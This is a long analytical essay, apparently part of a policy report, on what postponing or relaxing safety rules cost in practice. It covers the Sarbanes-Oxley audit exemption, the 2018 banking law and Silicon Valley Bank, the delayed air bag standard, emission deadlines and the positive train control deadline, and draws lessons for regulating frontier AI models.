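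Restatements are also an awkward measure because a company can correct only the errors that somebody finds. An auditor who tests controls for the first time may uncover old mistakes, so a duty that works can raise restatements before it lowers them. This may be why covered companies restated more often than exempt ones in 2005, just after the duty began. An exempt company with poor controls may never discover its errors, which would leave its record looking clean. The true gap between the two groups could therefore be larger than the measured one.

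Later figures are inconclusive. The SEC found that between 2014 and 2016, an average of 2.5% of small exempt companies had to make a significant restatement each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that the duty covered. The rate was 4% for newly listed companies exempt under the JOBS Act, but those companies were also younger, and young companies make more mistakes. Outside auditors also miss many problems. In one study that GAO reviewed in 2025, they had given a favourable opinion on controls at 66% of the companies whose accounts later proved unreliable.

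*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) is the fullest attempt to weigh the exemption. Ge and colleagues looked for exempt companies that reported effective controls when their controls were probably weak. From 2007 to 2014, exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees. Companies that misreported their controls lost $719 million in operating performance because they did not fix the faults. Their share prices also fell later than they should have, and Ge and colleagues valued that delay at $935 million.

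The two losses should not be added together and compared, at $1.65 billion, with the $388 million in savings. A delayed fall in a share price mostly moves money between investors, because people who sold in time gained what later buyers lost. The $719 million is closer to a real loss, and it is almost twice the savings. This comparison still leaves out the staff time that exempt companies saved, which could narrow the gap considerably. It also depends on weak controls that companies never disclosed, which researchers can only infer. The result makes it doubtful that the exemption saved more than it lost, but it does not show that every company should lose the exemption. Well-run companies saved money at little risk, and the losses came from companies that had weak controls and did not report them.

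In May 2026, the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposed exempting about 1,596 more companies by requiring the auditor's opinion only from those with a float of at least $2 billion and five years as a public company. The SEC estimated the benefits of the whole package, which also cuts other disclosures, at about $1.87 billion a year and the costs at $73,960 a year. The cost figure is so low because it includes only companies' compliance costs. The SEC discussed losses to investors from less reliable information but gave them no monetary value, and leaving those losses out of the total makes almost any exemption look good.

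Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposed the plan in a letter to the SEC, calculated that it would cut the number of companies with a compulsory auditor's opinion by 58%. The exemption began as extra time for the smallest companies, but the five-year condition would extend it to some very large ones, including GE Vernova, an energy company with a public float of $144 billion that had separated from General Electric less than five years earlier.

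### The 2018 banking law

The Dodd-Frank Act, which gave small companies their audit exemption, also required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to apply stricter standards to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These groups had to hold more capital and more assets that they could sell quickly, and show each year that they could survive a severe recession.

In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, which released about two dozen groups. Congress also let the Federal Reserve decide which of the stricter standards to keep for groups with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. In 2019 the Federal Reserve and other regulators issued "tailoring" rules that sorted large banks into four categories and applied the lightest requirements to most banks in that range. Regulators therefore made many of the choices that later mattered.

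This change came eight years after the original law, and most of the standards had applied for years, so it is at best a borderline case of early simplification. But some of the duties were much newer than the law. The liquidity rule at the centre of the later dispute did not fully apply until January 2017.

Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the threshold. The bank served technology companies, and its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021 as those companies deposited the money they were raising. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8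 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed it that morning.

### What the Federal Reserve's review found

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the failure in April 2023. He blamed the bank's directors and managers first, for failing to manage basic risks. For instance, when the bank's model showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, managers changed the model's assumptions and kept the bonds.

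Supervisors had noticed many of the problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. But supervisors were slow to make it fix them, and Barr attributed part of this delay to a change in supervisory culture after 2018. Staff interviewed for the review said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. The Federal Reserve had also cut its supervisory staff by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. These changes in supervision did not require an amendment to the law. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected that a single board member had produced the review and that the others had not reviewed it before publication.

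The review also estimated what the old rules would have required. The liquidity coverage ratio divides the assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash by the cash it would expect to lose in 30 days of stress:

liquidity coverage ratio = liquid assets ÷ expected net outflow over 30 days

Under the rules before 2019, Silicon Valley Bank would have needed a liquidity coverage ratio of at least 100%. It would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. Under the 2019 rules, the ratio did not apply to it. The new timetable for stress tests also meant that the bank would not have faced the Federal Reserve's test until 2024, although it passed $100 billion in assets in 2021.

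### Whether the old rules would have saved the bank

Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve when it wrote the 2019 rules, denied that they had caused the failure. There are good arguments for his view. The expected withdrawals over two days came to more than $140 billion, far more than the liquidity ratio assumes for a month. The bank could also have met the ratio by replacing some mortgage bonds with government bonds of the same maturity, which would have been easier to sell but would have lost value just as quickly when interest rates rose. An earlier stress test might not have helped either, because the Federal Reserve's main scenarios at the time assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis.

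Stricter capital rules might have achieved less than it seems. The old rules would have made the bank subtract from its capital any losses on bonds classed as available for sale, which were about $2.5 billion before tax at the end of 2022. It had about $15 billion of further losses on bonds classed as held to maturity, which neither set of rules counted. Andreas Fuster and James Vickery's *Regulation and Risk Shuffling in Bank Securities Portfolios* (2018) had already examined how large banks reacted when regulators started counting the first kind of loss. It found little sign that the banks had reduced their risk. Instead, they had moved bonds, especially those most exposed to interest rates, into the category where losses did not count.

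The best argument for the old rules is that a bank falling below the required ratio in December would have had to tell its supervisors, and explain how it would recover, about three months before the run. Supervisors who felt pressure to collect more evidence could then have cited a clear breach. Still, the same supervisors had been slow to act on 31 findings, and stricter requirements might not have prevented the bank's failure. Barr concluded only that they would probably have made it more resilient.

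*Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, by Erica Jiang and colleagues, estimates the losses that rising interest rates caused at thousands of American banks. About 10% of the banks had larger unrecognised losses than Silicon Valley Bank, but only 1% relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. Silicon Valley Bank therefore probably failed from the combination of its losses and customers who could all withdraw their money at once, rather than from the losses alone. A liquidity rule addresses the risk of mass withdrawals more directly than a capital rule does, although the standard liquidity ratio would have underestimated how fast these customers would withdraw.

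Two other banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion, Signature Bank and First Republic, failed in the same spring, while no larger American bank did. This pattern is weaker evidence against the 2018 law than it seems. The stricter standards of 2010 applied to holding companies, and neither bank belonged to one, so most of those standards would not have covered them even without the 2018 law. The affected range also contains too few banks for the kind of comparison that the audit threshold allowed.

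An administrative accident in 1983 gives better evidence on supervision itself. A regulator of American savings banks moved one of its offices from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the examiners decided not to go. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, compares the savings banks under that office with others that had the same rules but normal supervision. The banks that lost examiners grew faster, took more risk, and had more costly failures. This supports Barr's concern about weaker supervision after 2018, because it shows that banks take more risk when examiners are scarce, even if the rules stay the same.

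### From accounts and banks to safety duties

In both cases, part of the obligation survived. Small companies still had to assess their own controls, and mid-sized banks still had to meet some of the stricter standards. Weak enforcement was a separate problem in banking, where supervisors recorded serious faults at Silicon Valley Bank but did not make it fix them. Exempt companies later had to correct their accounts somewhat more often than covered ones, and the exemption may have cost more than it saved. Nobody can say with confidence whether the old rules would have prevented Silicon Valley Bank's collapse.

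The audit evidence applies best to duties that bring in an outside assessor. Dropping the outside check while keeping the self-assessment removes the people with the least reason to overlook a problem. The quality of the check matters too. Auditors missed weak controls at most of the companies whose accounts later proved wrong, and tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are much newer than auditing.

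Thresholds could be easier to avoid in AI than in finance. AI rules usually base the threshold on the computing power used in training, which a developer can plan far more precisely than a company can control its share price. If heavy duties start at a fixed amount, some developers may train just below it, as some companies kept their float just below $75 million. Their models could still be as risky as models above the threshold, because better training methods can make a model more capable with the same amount of computing.

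Accounting errors are common enough for researchers to count thousands of them, but a catastrophe caused by a frontier model might happen once or never. Evidence on frontier models is therefore likely to consist more of arguments over individual cases, like the one over Silicon Valley Bank, than of statistics like those on restatements.

That argument could at least start from an estimate of the bank's shortfall. The Federal Reserve could calculate the missing 9% and 17% because the bank still had to report detailed figures, even though the liquidity ratio no longer applied to it. Legislators who relax a safety duty could keep the reporting requirement that went with it. Reporting usually costs much less than the duty, and without it investigators may be unable to tell after an accident whether the original rule would have made a difference.

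## Estimating the cost of delay: air bags and car emissions

Car safety offers firmer evidence than the failure of a single bank. Tens of thousands of Americans died on the roads each year, and researchers can compare deaths in cars with and without a safety device. They can therefore estimate how many people died because of a delay, although the estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. In the same period, Congress also set emissions limits that the same companies had to meet, and their response helps explain why some postponed deadlines still produce new technology.

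### The long history of Standard 208

In 1967 the US Department of Transportation issued Standard 208, which required seat belts in all new cars. Few people wore them, so the department turned to "passive restraints", which protect occupants without requiring them to do anything. One kind was the air bag, and the other was the automatic seat belt, which moves into place when the occupant closes the door or starts the car. Justice White wrote in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) that the standard had been the subject of about 60 rulemaking notices.

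The Department of Transportation proposed passive restraints in 1969. By 1972 it had required them for the front seats of all cars built after August 1975. Until then carmakers could instead install an "ignition interlock", which stopped the car from starting until people in the front had fastened their belts. Most chose the interlock, and drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress banned interlock requirements and gave itself a veto over any future standard that went beyond seat belts. The department then postponed passive restraints by a year, and in 1976 Secretary William Coleman suspended the requirement. Coleman accepted that the technology was feasible and affordable but expected the public to resist it, and proposed a trial in up to 500,000 cars.

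Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary and issued a new requirement in 1977. Large cars had to have passive restraints from model year 1982, and all cars by model year 1984. The requirement survived a court challenge and Congress did not veto it, so carmakers began to prepare.

By early 1981 the American car industry was in deep trouble. In a 6 April statement (Reagan Library, 1981), President Reagan blamed "strangling regulations" and the weak economy for about 500,000 layoffs, and promised to help the industry "restore its competitive position". His administration planned to ease or remove more than 30 safety and emission rules. The Christian Science Monitor's *US seeks letup to aid Detroit* reported that the administration expected this to save carmakers more than $1 billion by 1986. In May, Japanese carmakers agreed to cut their exports to the United States by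 7.7%. However, the US International Trade Commission had found that imports hurt the industry less than the recession and other factors did, according to a Congressional Research Service brief (1980, later updated).

That April, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency in charge of the standard, delayed the requirement for large cars by a year and proposed abolishing it altogether. NHTSA abolished the requirement in October.

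NHTSA's official reason, which had little to do with Japan, was that it could not reliably predict that the rule would raise belt use by even five percentage points. It did not think such an uncertain benefit justified spending about $1 billion. In 1977 it had expected carmakers to put air bags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners would be able to detach most of these belts and leave them detached.

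### Why the Supreme Court asked for reasons

State Farm, a large car insurer, challenged the decision in court. Carmakers replied that judges should treat the withdrawal of a rule as leniently as a decision never to make one. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the law on car safety standards covers orders "revoking" a standard in the same terms as orders "establishing" one. Justice White also reasoned that when an agency issues a rule, it has already concluded that the rule serves the purpose Congress set. If it changes its mind, it must explain why more fully than if it had decided not to act in the first place.

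NHTSA's explanation failed mainly because the agency's objection was to detachable belts. That objection might have justified banning such belts as a way to comply. But NHTSA still believed that air bags worked, and it had not considered requiring them. All nine justices agreed on this point.

Five justices also faulted NHTSA's reasoning about the belts. Occasional users have to remember to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until somebody disconnects it. Forgetful people should therefore wear automatic belts more often than manual ones, and NHTSA had not addressed this difference. The other four justices found its explanation adequate. Surveys had shown high use of automatic belts, but the drivers surveyed had chosen to buy cars with those belts, and the cars would not start unless the belts were fastened.

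The court did not order NHTSA to keep the rule. It said an agency may withdraw a safety rule because of serious doubts about whether it will work, as long as the agency discusses the evidence and explains its judgment. The decision does not apply to Congress, which needs no such reasons to repeal a law, so it could not have stopped the audit exemption of 2010, for example.

The ruling also did not restore the lost time. In October 1982, a year after the rescission, NHTSA reported that carmakers could not practicably comply before September 1985. Under the 1977 rule, every new car would have complied by about September 1983. NHTSA issued a replacement in July 1984 and phased it in between September 1986 and September 1989. The Justice Department later told the Supreme Court, in another case, that the standard had by then been through nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation.

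Carmakers first met the new rule mostly with automatic belts, but buyers preferred air bags, and in 1988 Chrysler committed to switching. NHTSA later required air bags for both front seats in all cars built after September 1997. Carmakers had installed them in every new car a year before that requirement took effect.

### Working out the lives lost

The calculation needs the number of lives the equipment would save each year if every car had it, and the share of cars that lacked it because of the delay. Kahane reasons similarly in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* that a device's percentage effect on deaths stays fairly stable, while the number of lives saved depends on how many cars have it and how far people drive them.

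Suppose each model year makes up a tenth of the cars on the road and lasts for ten years. If one model year lacks the equipment, a tenth of all cars lack it for ten years. The total loss then equals one full year of benefits:

lives lost per model year = annual benefit × 1/10 × 10 years = annual benefit

The date by which all new cars had to comply slipped six model years, from 1984 to 1990. In 1977 NHTSA predicted that air bags would save 9,000 lives a year, so the delay would have led to 6 × 9,000 = 54,000 additional deaths.

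Most of these deaths would have come after the delay ended. Without the delay, only a tenth of the cars on the road would have had air bags in the first year, rising to six-tenths in the sixth. The six yearly shares add up to 2.1, so about 19,000 people would have died during the delay. The other 35,000 would have died later, in cars that carmakers had sold without air bags and that were still legal to drive.

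The one-year postponement of April 1981 would have led to far less loss of life on its own, because it covered only large cars. If those were a quarter of sales, about 2,250 lives would have been lost, based on the 1977 estimate.

But the 1977 estimate was much too high. According to a later review by NHTSA, the agency's analysts had assumed that air bags would prevent nearly all deaths in frontal crashes at up to 35 miles per hour, because they had protected dummies in test crashes into a barrier at that speed. The analysts therefore predicted a 40% reduction in deaths overall. In 1984 two analysts separately examined about 800 real deaths of people who had not worn belts. They concluded that air bags would probably not have prevented about three-quarters of them because, for example, the car was hit from the side or the occupant was thrown out. NHTSA then lowered its predictions to as little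 as a 20% reduction, or 4,570 lives saved a year.

Data from real crashes later gave an even lower figure. For several years many cars had an air bag for the driver but none for the front passenger, so researchers could use passengers as a comparison group. In crashes of cars without air bags, 22,535 drivers and 24,168 front passengers died, or 0.93 drivers for each passenger. In cars with only a driver's air bag, 3,654 drivers and 4,420 passengers died, a ratio of 0.83. The air bag had therefore lowered drivers' risk of death by about 11%. A second method, which compared frontal crashes with other crashes, gave 13%, and NHTSA settled on 12%. Scaling down the 1984 prediction to match that estimate gives about 2,700 lives saved a year and a total of about 16,000 lives lost to the delay.

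Even this assumes that carmakers would have used air bags, when in 1981 nearly all planned to use automatic belts. With those belts, the loss depends on how many more people would have worn one. The 1984 prediction implies about 22,850 front-seat deaths a year, since 4,570 is 20% of that number. An ordinary lap and shoulder belt reduces the risk of death by about 45%, so each additional percentage point of belt use would save roughly 100 lives a year. A five-point rise would save about 500, and a 13-point rise, which the appeals court had treated as the level needed to justify the rule's cost, would save about 1,300.

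Carmakers eventually sold 31 million cars with automatic belts. In 1987 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, checked the automatic belts in parked cars. Owners had unbuckled more than 99% of the belts that combined a lap and a shoulder strap, which then worked like manual belts, but over 95% of the shoulder-only belts were still connected. NHTSA had been right to worry about the combined belts but would have been wrong about the shoulder-only belts, which made up about half of eventual sales.

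Shoulder-only belts were less effective, partly because many people did not fasten the separate lap belt. They reduced deaths by about 32%. About 84% of people used them in the 1990s, compared with 14% who wore manual belts in 1984. If half the cars of the 1980s had been fitted with shoulder-only belts, and drivers had used them at the 1990s rate, about 2,500 fewer people would have died each year.

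| What carmakers would have installed | Lives saved a year if every car had it | Lives lost over six model years |
|---|---|---|
| Air bags, 40% effective (1977 prediction) | 9,000 | 54,000 |
| Air bags, 20% effective (low 1984 prediction) | 4,570 | 27,000 |
| Air bags, 12% effective (measured later) | 2,700 | 16,000 |
| Automatic belts, half of them shoulder-only | 2,500 | 15,000 |
| Automatic belts, belt use up 13 points | 1,300 | 8,000 |
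| Automatic belts, belt use up 5 points | 500 | 3,000 |

The estimate also depends on the starting date. Counting from the 1972 version of the rule, which would have applied from model year 1976, gives 14 lost model years instead of six. With the measured effect of air bags, the loss rises from 16,000 lives to about 38,000. But the higher figure is only right if carmakers could have equipped every car with working air bags by 1975, which is much less certain.

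The most defensible starting point in the table is the total of about 15,000, because it reflects what carmakers planned to install and how drivers later behaved. It is still rough, and there are several reasons to adjust it.

### Dangerous air bags, belt laws and better designs

Air bags killed some of the people they were meant to protect. Early designs often burst out at 200 miles per hour or more, which endangered anyone sitting too close. By January 2009, NHTSA had confirmed that air bags had killed 191 infants and children and 92 adult drivers in fairly low-speed crashes. Children aged 12 or under in the front passenger seat had a 22% higher risk of death with an early air bag than without one. In head-on impacts, infants in rear-facing seats were about five and a half times as likely to die.

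If carmakers had used air bags in the early 1980s, deaths caused by air bags would have started sooner. They might also have been more common, because fewer people wore belts then and parents had not yet learned to put children in the back. The estimate for drivers compares all deaths, so it already includes drivers killed by air bags, and only children's deaths need to be subtracted separately. Even 100 children's deaths a year, far more than NHTSA recorded, would lower the annual benefit from 2,700 lives to 2,600.

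The case for passenger air bags was weaker. In late 1996 NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved 1,500 drivers but only 164 passengers, partly because fewer cars had passenger air bags. A legislature worried about children could have required driver air bags first. NHTSA's 1984 rule did something similar by letting carmakers leave the passenger seat without automatic protection until 1993 if the driver had an air bag.

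Belt use also rose, from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987, as 29 states passed laws requiring people to wear belts. At roughly 100 lives per percentage point, that rise saved about 2,900 lives a year, slightly more than air bags in every car would have saved. It also left fewer deaths for air bags to prevent. By 1990 belt use had reached 49%, which would have reduced the benefit of air bags by about a sixth. Because most of the losses from the delay would have come in the late 1980s and 1990s, the 16,000 estimate for air bags should probably be closer to 14,000. The estimate for automatic belts would fall by more, because automatic belts add little once most people already buckle up.

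The delay may have helped bring about the belt laws, which would weaken the case against it. Under the 1984 rule, the requirement for automatic protection would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed adequate belt laws by 1989. This gave carmakers a strong reason to campaign for such laws. If the delay brought the laws forward by several years, it may have prevented about as many deaths as it caused. But several other countries had already passed belt laws, so American states might have done so anyway.

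*Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates* (Thompson, Segui‐Gomez and Graham, 2002) compared the 1984 predictions with what happened. NHTSA's most important errors were overestimating how well air bags worked and how many people would die without them, and underestimating how many people would wear belts. All three errors made the rule look better than it was. Thompson and colleagues still considered air bags a reasonable investment.

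Postponing the rule also saved money. *Airbag Benefits, Airbag Costs* (2004) puts the cost of the 250 million frontal air bags then in American cars at $54 billion, or $216 each. Installing two in each of ten million cars would cost about $4.3 billion. If that saves 2,700 lives for each model year, the cost is about $1.6 million per life saved, compared with less than $500,000 under the 1977 prediction. Neither figure includes the injuries that air bags prevent.

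Some of the delay might have been worthwhile if engineers had used it to make air bags safer. Carmakers had known since the early 1970s that air bags could hurt children, and NHTSA had cited this risk as one reason for earlier postponements. But carmakers offered no air bags on new cars between model years 1976 and 1983, so they learned nothing from real crashes in those years. Gentler air bags arrived only after millions of cars had the early ones and investigators had found that these were killing children. NHTSA changed its crash test in 1997 to allow air bags that inflated with less force, and required more advanced designs from 2003. These changes made air bags safer for children without noticeably reducing protection for adults.

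Coleman's trial would have been a better use of the time. It would have shown how well air bags protected drivers, though half a million cars might have been too few to reveal a danger as rare as the one to children. Adams cancelled the trial in favour of a general requirement, which NHTSA then cancelled, so the country got neither the protection nor the data.

Carmakers might also have added safety equipment without any rule. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) separated what carmakers did voluntarily from what federal car safety standards made them do, and attributed 63% of the net benefits between 1968 and 2019 to the standards. The voluntary share was therefore large, but the eight model years without air bags suggest that few would have been installed voluntarily in the early 1980s.

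### The 1970 emission deadlines

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress also required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. Carmakers could not meet these targets with the technology they had. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, call such rules "technology-forcing", because firms have to develop something new to comply. A law that required AI developers to demonstrate a level of safety that no current test can establish would be technology-forcing too.

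A technology-forcing rule can require a particular device or only a result. The emission limits set a result, in grams of pollution per mile, and left the method to carmakers. Standard 208 also set a result, based on the injuries to a dummy in a crash at 30 miles per hour. This flexibility usually lowers costs, but it also let carmakers pass the crash test with belts that drivers could disconnect.

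Setting such a target is difficult because regulators have to estimate what an industry can invent. Firms may spend heavily and still miss a target that is too ambitious, but they have no reason to invent anything if it is too easy.

Congress and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postponed the emission deadlines at least four times. In 1973 the EPA gave carmakers more time but set weaker interim limits for model year 1975. Congress gave them another year in 1974, during the energy crisis. In March 1975 the EPA suspended the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits for one more year. In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon target to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide targets to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, which lowered the required cut from 90% to 75%.

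The delay was therefore five years for hydrocarbons, six for carbon monoxide and 18 for nitrogen oxides. In 1990 Congress ordered a further 60% cut in nitrogen oxides by 1994, which brought the limit back to 0.4 grams. Cars eventually became far cleaner than the 1970 law required. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, found that new American vehicles emit over 99% less air pollution per mile than they did when standards began in 1967.

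The extra pollution is easy to estimate roughly. A car that emits 1.0 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile instead of 0.4 produces an extra 60 kilograms over 100,000 miles. Ten million such cars produce an extra 600,000 tonnes. Estimating how many deaths that pollution causes is much harder than counting crash victims, because the harm depends on where people drive, the weather and who breathes the air, and the deaths can't be traced to particular cars.

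### Whether the deadline forced the catalytic converter

Despite the extensions, by 1975 carmakers had introduced the catalytic converter, which turns harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones. They had introduced air bags by 1973, but stopped offering them a few years later. Lee and colleagues consider the two cases close to an ideal natural experiment, because the same companies faced two sets of demanding rules at about the same time.

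The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave argued in a 2002 paper that the difference was credibility. Carmakers believed the EPA's deadlines because only Congress could move them, whereas NHTSA could postpone its own rule and therefore came under constant pressure to do so. Gerard and Lave studied the emission rules again in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005).

The credibility argument fits the history of Standard 208 well, since NHTSA and its parent department repeatedly changed dates on their own authority. It fits the emission rules less well. The EPA could grant only short extensions without a new law, which made postponement harder but did not prevent it. The EPA postponed limits in 1973 and 1975, and Congress granted more time in 1974 and 1977.

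Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave compared the two agencies without looking closely enough at the technologies. A device's first appearance on the market does not show that carmakers could install it in every car, especially when they had to develop it with outside suppliers. Air bags may have been harder to perfect. Earlier work by Lee and colleagues found that the emission rules increased innovation, which supports part of the credibility argument. But it does not show that an equally firm deadline would have had the same effect on air bags.

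California is another possible cause. The Clean Air Act allowed the state to set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) calls its early use of this power a major reason why catalytic converters became standard. Carmakers that wanted to sell in California had to prepare for its limits even if Congress postponed the national ones, so federal credibility may be only part of the explanation.

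It is harder to say whether each extension weakened the next deadline. Carmakers missed a date, got more time, and asked again, which looks like the unravelling that Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts. The relaxed limit on nitrogen oxides suggests that they sometimes benefited from waiting. But the first catalytic converters did little to reduce nitrogen oxides, so carmakers also faced a technical obstacle. The dates alone do not show whether they held back effort because they expected another extension.

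The interim limits probably mattered more than the number of extensions. When the EPA postponed the full targets in 1973, carmakers still had to make cleaner cars for 1975, which required new equipment. But when Coleman suspended passive restraints in 1976, carmakers could keep selling cars with ordinary seat belts that most people did not wear. A legislature that needs to postpone a demanding safety duty can therefore keep some pressure on firms by requiring them to meet an easier version on the original date.

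## Accident investigations: railways, chemical plants and aircraft

The air bag estimates give a total for the deaths caused by the delay, but nobody can say which drivers those were. Accident investigators start with one crash or explosion and ask what would have prevented it. Sometimes a postponed rule required that safeguard, but in many such cases the rule would not have been in force in time even without the postponement, or would never have covered the train or plant involved. Politicians and journalists often blame the postponement without checking either point.

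### What investigators can establish

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates major transport accidents. After a derailment, its staff read the locomotive's recorder, test the brakes and signals, and interview the crew. They can then work out how a safety device that was not installed would have responded. For example, if a train entered a 30 mph curve at 78 mph, a device that brakes any train going too fast for the track ahead would have prevented the derailment.

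That conclusion covers only one train on one day. It does not address whether the railway would have met the original deadline, or account for any accidents the device caused and the other safety work the same money could have paid for. The NTSB recommends safety improvements and does not have to weigh their cost. It also does not "assign fault or blame", according to its report on a crash in Washington State, *Amtrak Passenger Train 501 Derailment* (2019).

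Most accidents also have several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented the accident. The same report lists 53 findings, on matters from driver training to radio channels. Better training might have been as effective as the missing device in preventing that derailment. If investigators added up the accidents that each safeguard "would have prevented", they would count many accidents more than once.

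### The train control deadline

Positive train control (PTC) stops a train when its driver makes a dangerous mistake. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position by satellite on most lines, and by transponders in the track on much of the route between Washington and Boston. It receives speed limits and other instructions by radio. As the train nears a slower section, the computer warns the driver and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond.

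The NTSB had wanted technology like positive train control (PTC) for decades. In *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*, its chairman, Sumwalt (2018), counted 150 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented, with almost 300 deaths. Congress acted after one of the worst, in September 2008, when a commuter train ran past a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages.

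A month later Congress required PTC by 31 December 2015 on main lines carrying passengers or chemicals that are poisonous to inhale. The system had to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. Railways often run trains on each other's tracks, so one company's locomotives also had to work with another's equipment.

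By 2013, according to GAO, only one of four major freight railways expected to meet the deadline. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), published less than four months before the deadline, covered 29 railways. Twenty expected to be one to five years late, three had no estimate, five expected to finish on time on their own tracks, and one had an exemption.

The railways had difficulties with PTC, which has more than 20 major components, many of them first-generation technology. Only two suppliers were making the central servers, and one small railway found thousands of defects when it tested its system. The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), was also short of staff, with 13 technical specialists to support the railways and review safety plans that could run to more than 5,000 pages. Its first review took about seven months.

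Most freight railways were trying to comply, unlike the firm in the earlier example that saved money by waiting for a postponement. By the end of 2014 they had fully or partly equipped 13,110 locomotives, up from 2,623 in 2011. But the FRA could not easily tell which railways were trying. GAO found that their annual reports often left out the problems they were having, and the FRA did not set up a task force to collect better data until May 2015.

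That month a passenger train derailed in Philadelphia, and a move in Congress to extend the deadline stalled. Railways then warned that without an extension they would probably have to shut down major routes, according to Metro Magazine's *GAO rail operators years behind schedule implementing PTC*. The FRA planned to start fining railways on 1 January 2016, with fines of up to $25,000 for deliberately failing to finish a section of track. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and let the FRA grant individual railways up to two more years.

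Congress attached conditions to those last two years, as the European Union later did when it gave makers of medical devices more time. *Positive Train Control* (Fleming, 2018) lists six. By the end of 2018, a railway had to have installed all the hardware, obtained the radio frequencies it needed and trained its staff. It also had to submit a new schedule for complying by the end of 2020 at the latest, and certify that it would meet that schedule. The largest railways had to be running or testing PTC in normal service on more than half of the track that needed it. Smaller ones could instead start such tests on one section or meet a substitute condition that the FRA approved.

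In September 2018, 32 of the 40 railways expected to use the extra time, either directly or through the owner of the track they ran on. But on 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, FRA's *Federal Railroad Administration Announces Landmark Achievement* (2020) reported that PTC was operating on all 57,536 route miles that required it.

Railways therefore still had to install PTC, but they did so five years late and on a somewhat smaller network. In 2015 the FRA had expected PTC on more than 68,000 miles. Some of the difference probably comes from exceptions, such as the one for freight lines that no longer carry poisonous gases. The FRA made that exception easier to get in 2012, and expected its amendments to save railways $620 million to $818 million over 20 years, according to GAO.

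This history is a partial exception to the theory that each postponement makes the next deadline less believable. The most likely reason is the conditions attached to the extra time. A railway could get an extension through 2019 and 2020 only if it had already bought and installed the equipment, and by then it had little left to save by waiting.

### Philadelphia, DuPont and Cayce

People often cite three passenger train crashes as the price of the extension, but only one of them fits that description well.

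The Philadelphia derailment of 12 May 2015 killed eight people. The train entered a 50 mph curve at 106 mph, and positive train control (PTC) would have prevented the accident. But the original deadline for installing PTC was still more than seven months away, and Congress had not yet extended it. At most, a shorter timetable in 2008 might have saved those passengers.

A much simpler measure might also have saved them. The line already had an older braking system, which railways can set to enforce a speed limit at a particular place. Hart (2015), in *Oversight of the Amtrak Accident in Philadelphia*, told Congress that the system was set this way at the curve for southbound trains, which had to slow down more, but not for northbound trains like the one in the accident. That December, Amtrak, the national passenger railway, finished installing PTC on the tracks it owned between Washington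 and Boston. It met the original deadline there even though Congress had just removed the obligation to do so.

The crash near DuPont, Washington, on 18 December 2017 came almost two years after the original deadline for positive train control (PTC). An Amtrak train on its first regular trip over a rebuilt line took a 30 mph curve at about 78 mph and fell from a bridge onto a motorway. Three passengers died. The NTSB concluded that PTC would have stopped the train before the curve. Sound Transit, the public agency that owned the track, had installed the equipment on the line and the locomotives but had not finished connecting it to the dispatching centre.

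The extension probably contributed to these deaths, because it made it legal to open the line without PTC. If Congress had kept the 2015 date, Sound Transit might still have been late, as most railways were, and the FRA might have fined it and let the trains run. But a regulator can delay a new service far more easily than it can shut down one that commuters depend on, and passengers here already had trains on an older route along the coast. Congress could have given more time to existing services and kept the original date for new ones. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that the FRA ban passenger trains from new or rebuilt lines until PTC was working.

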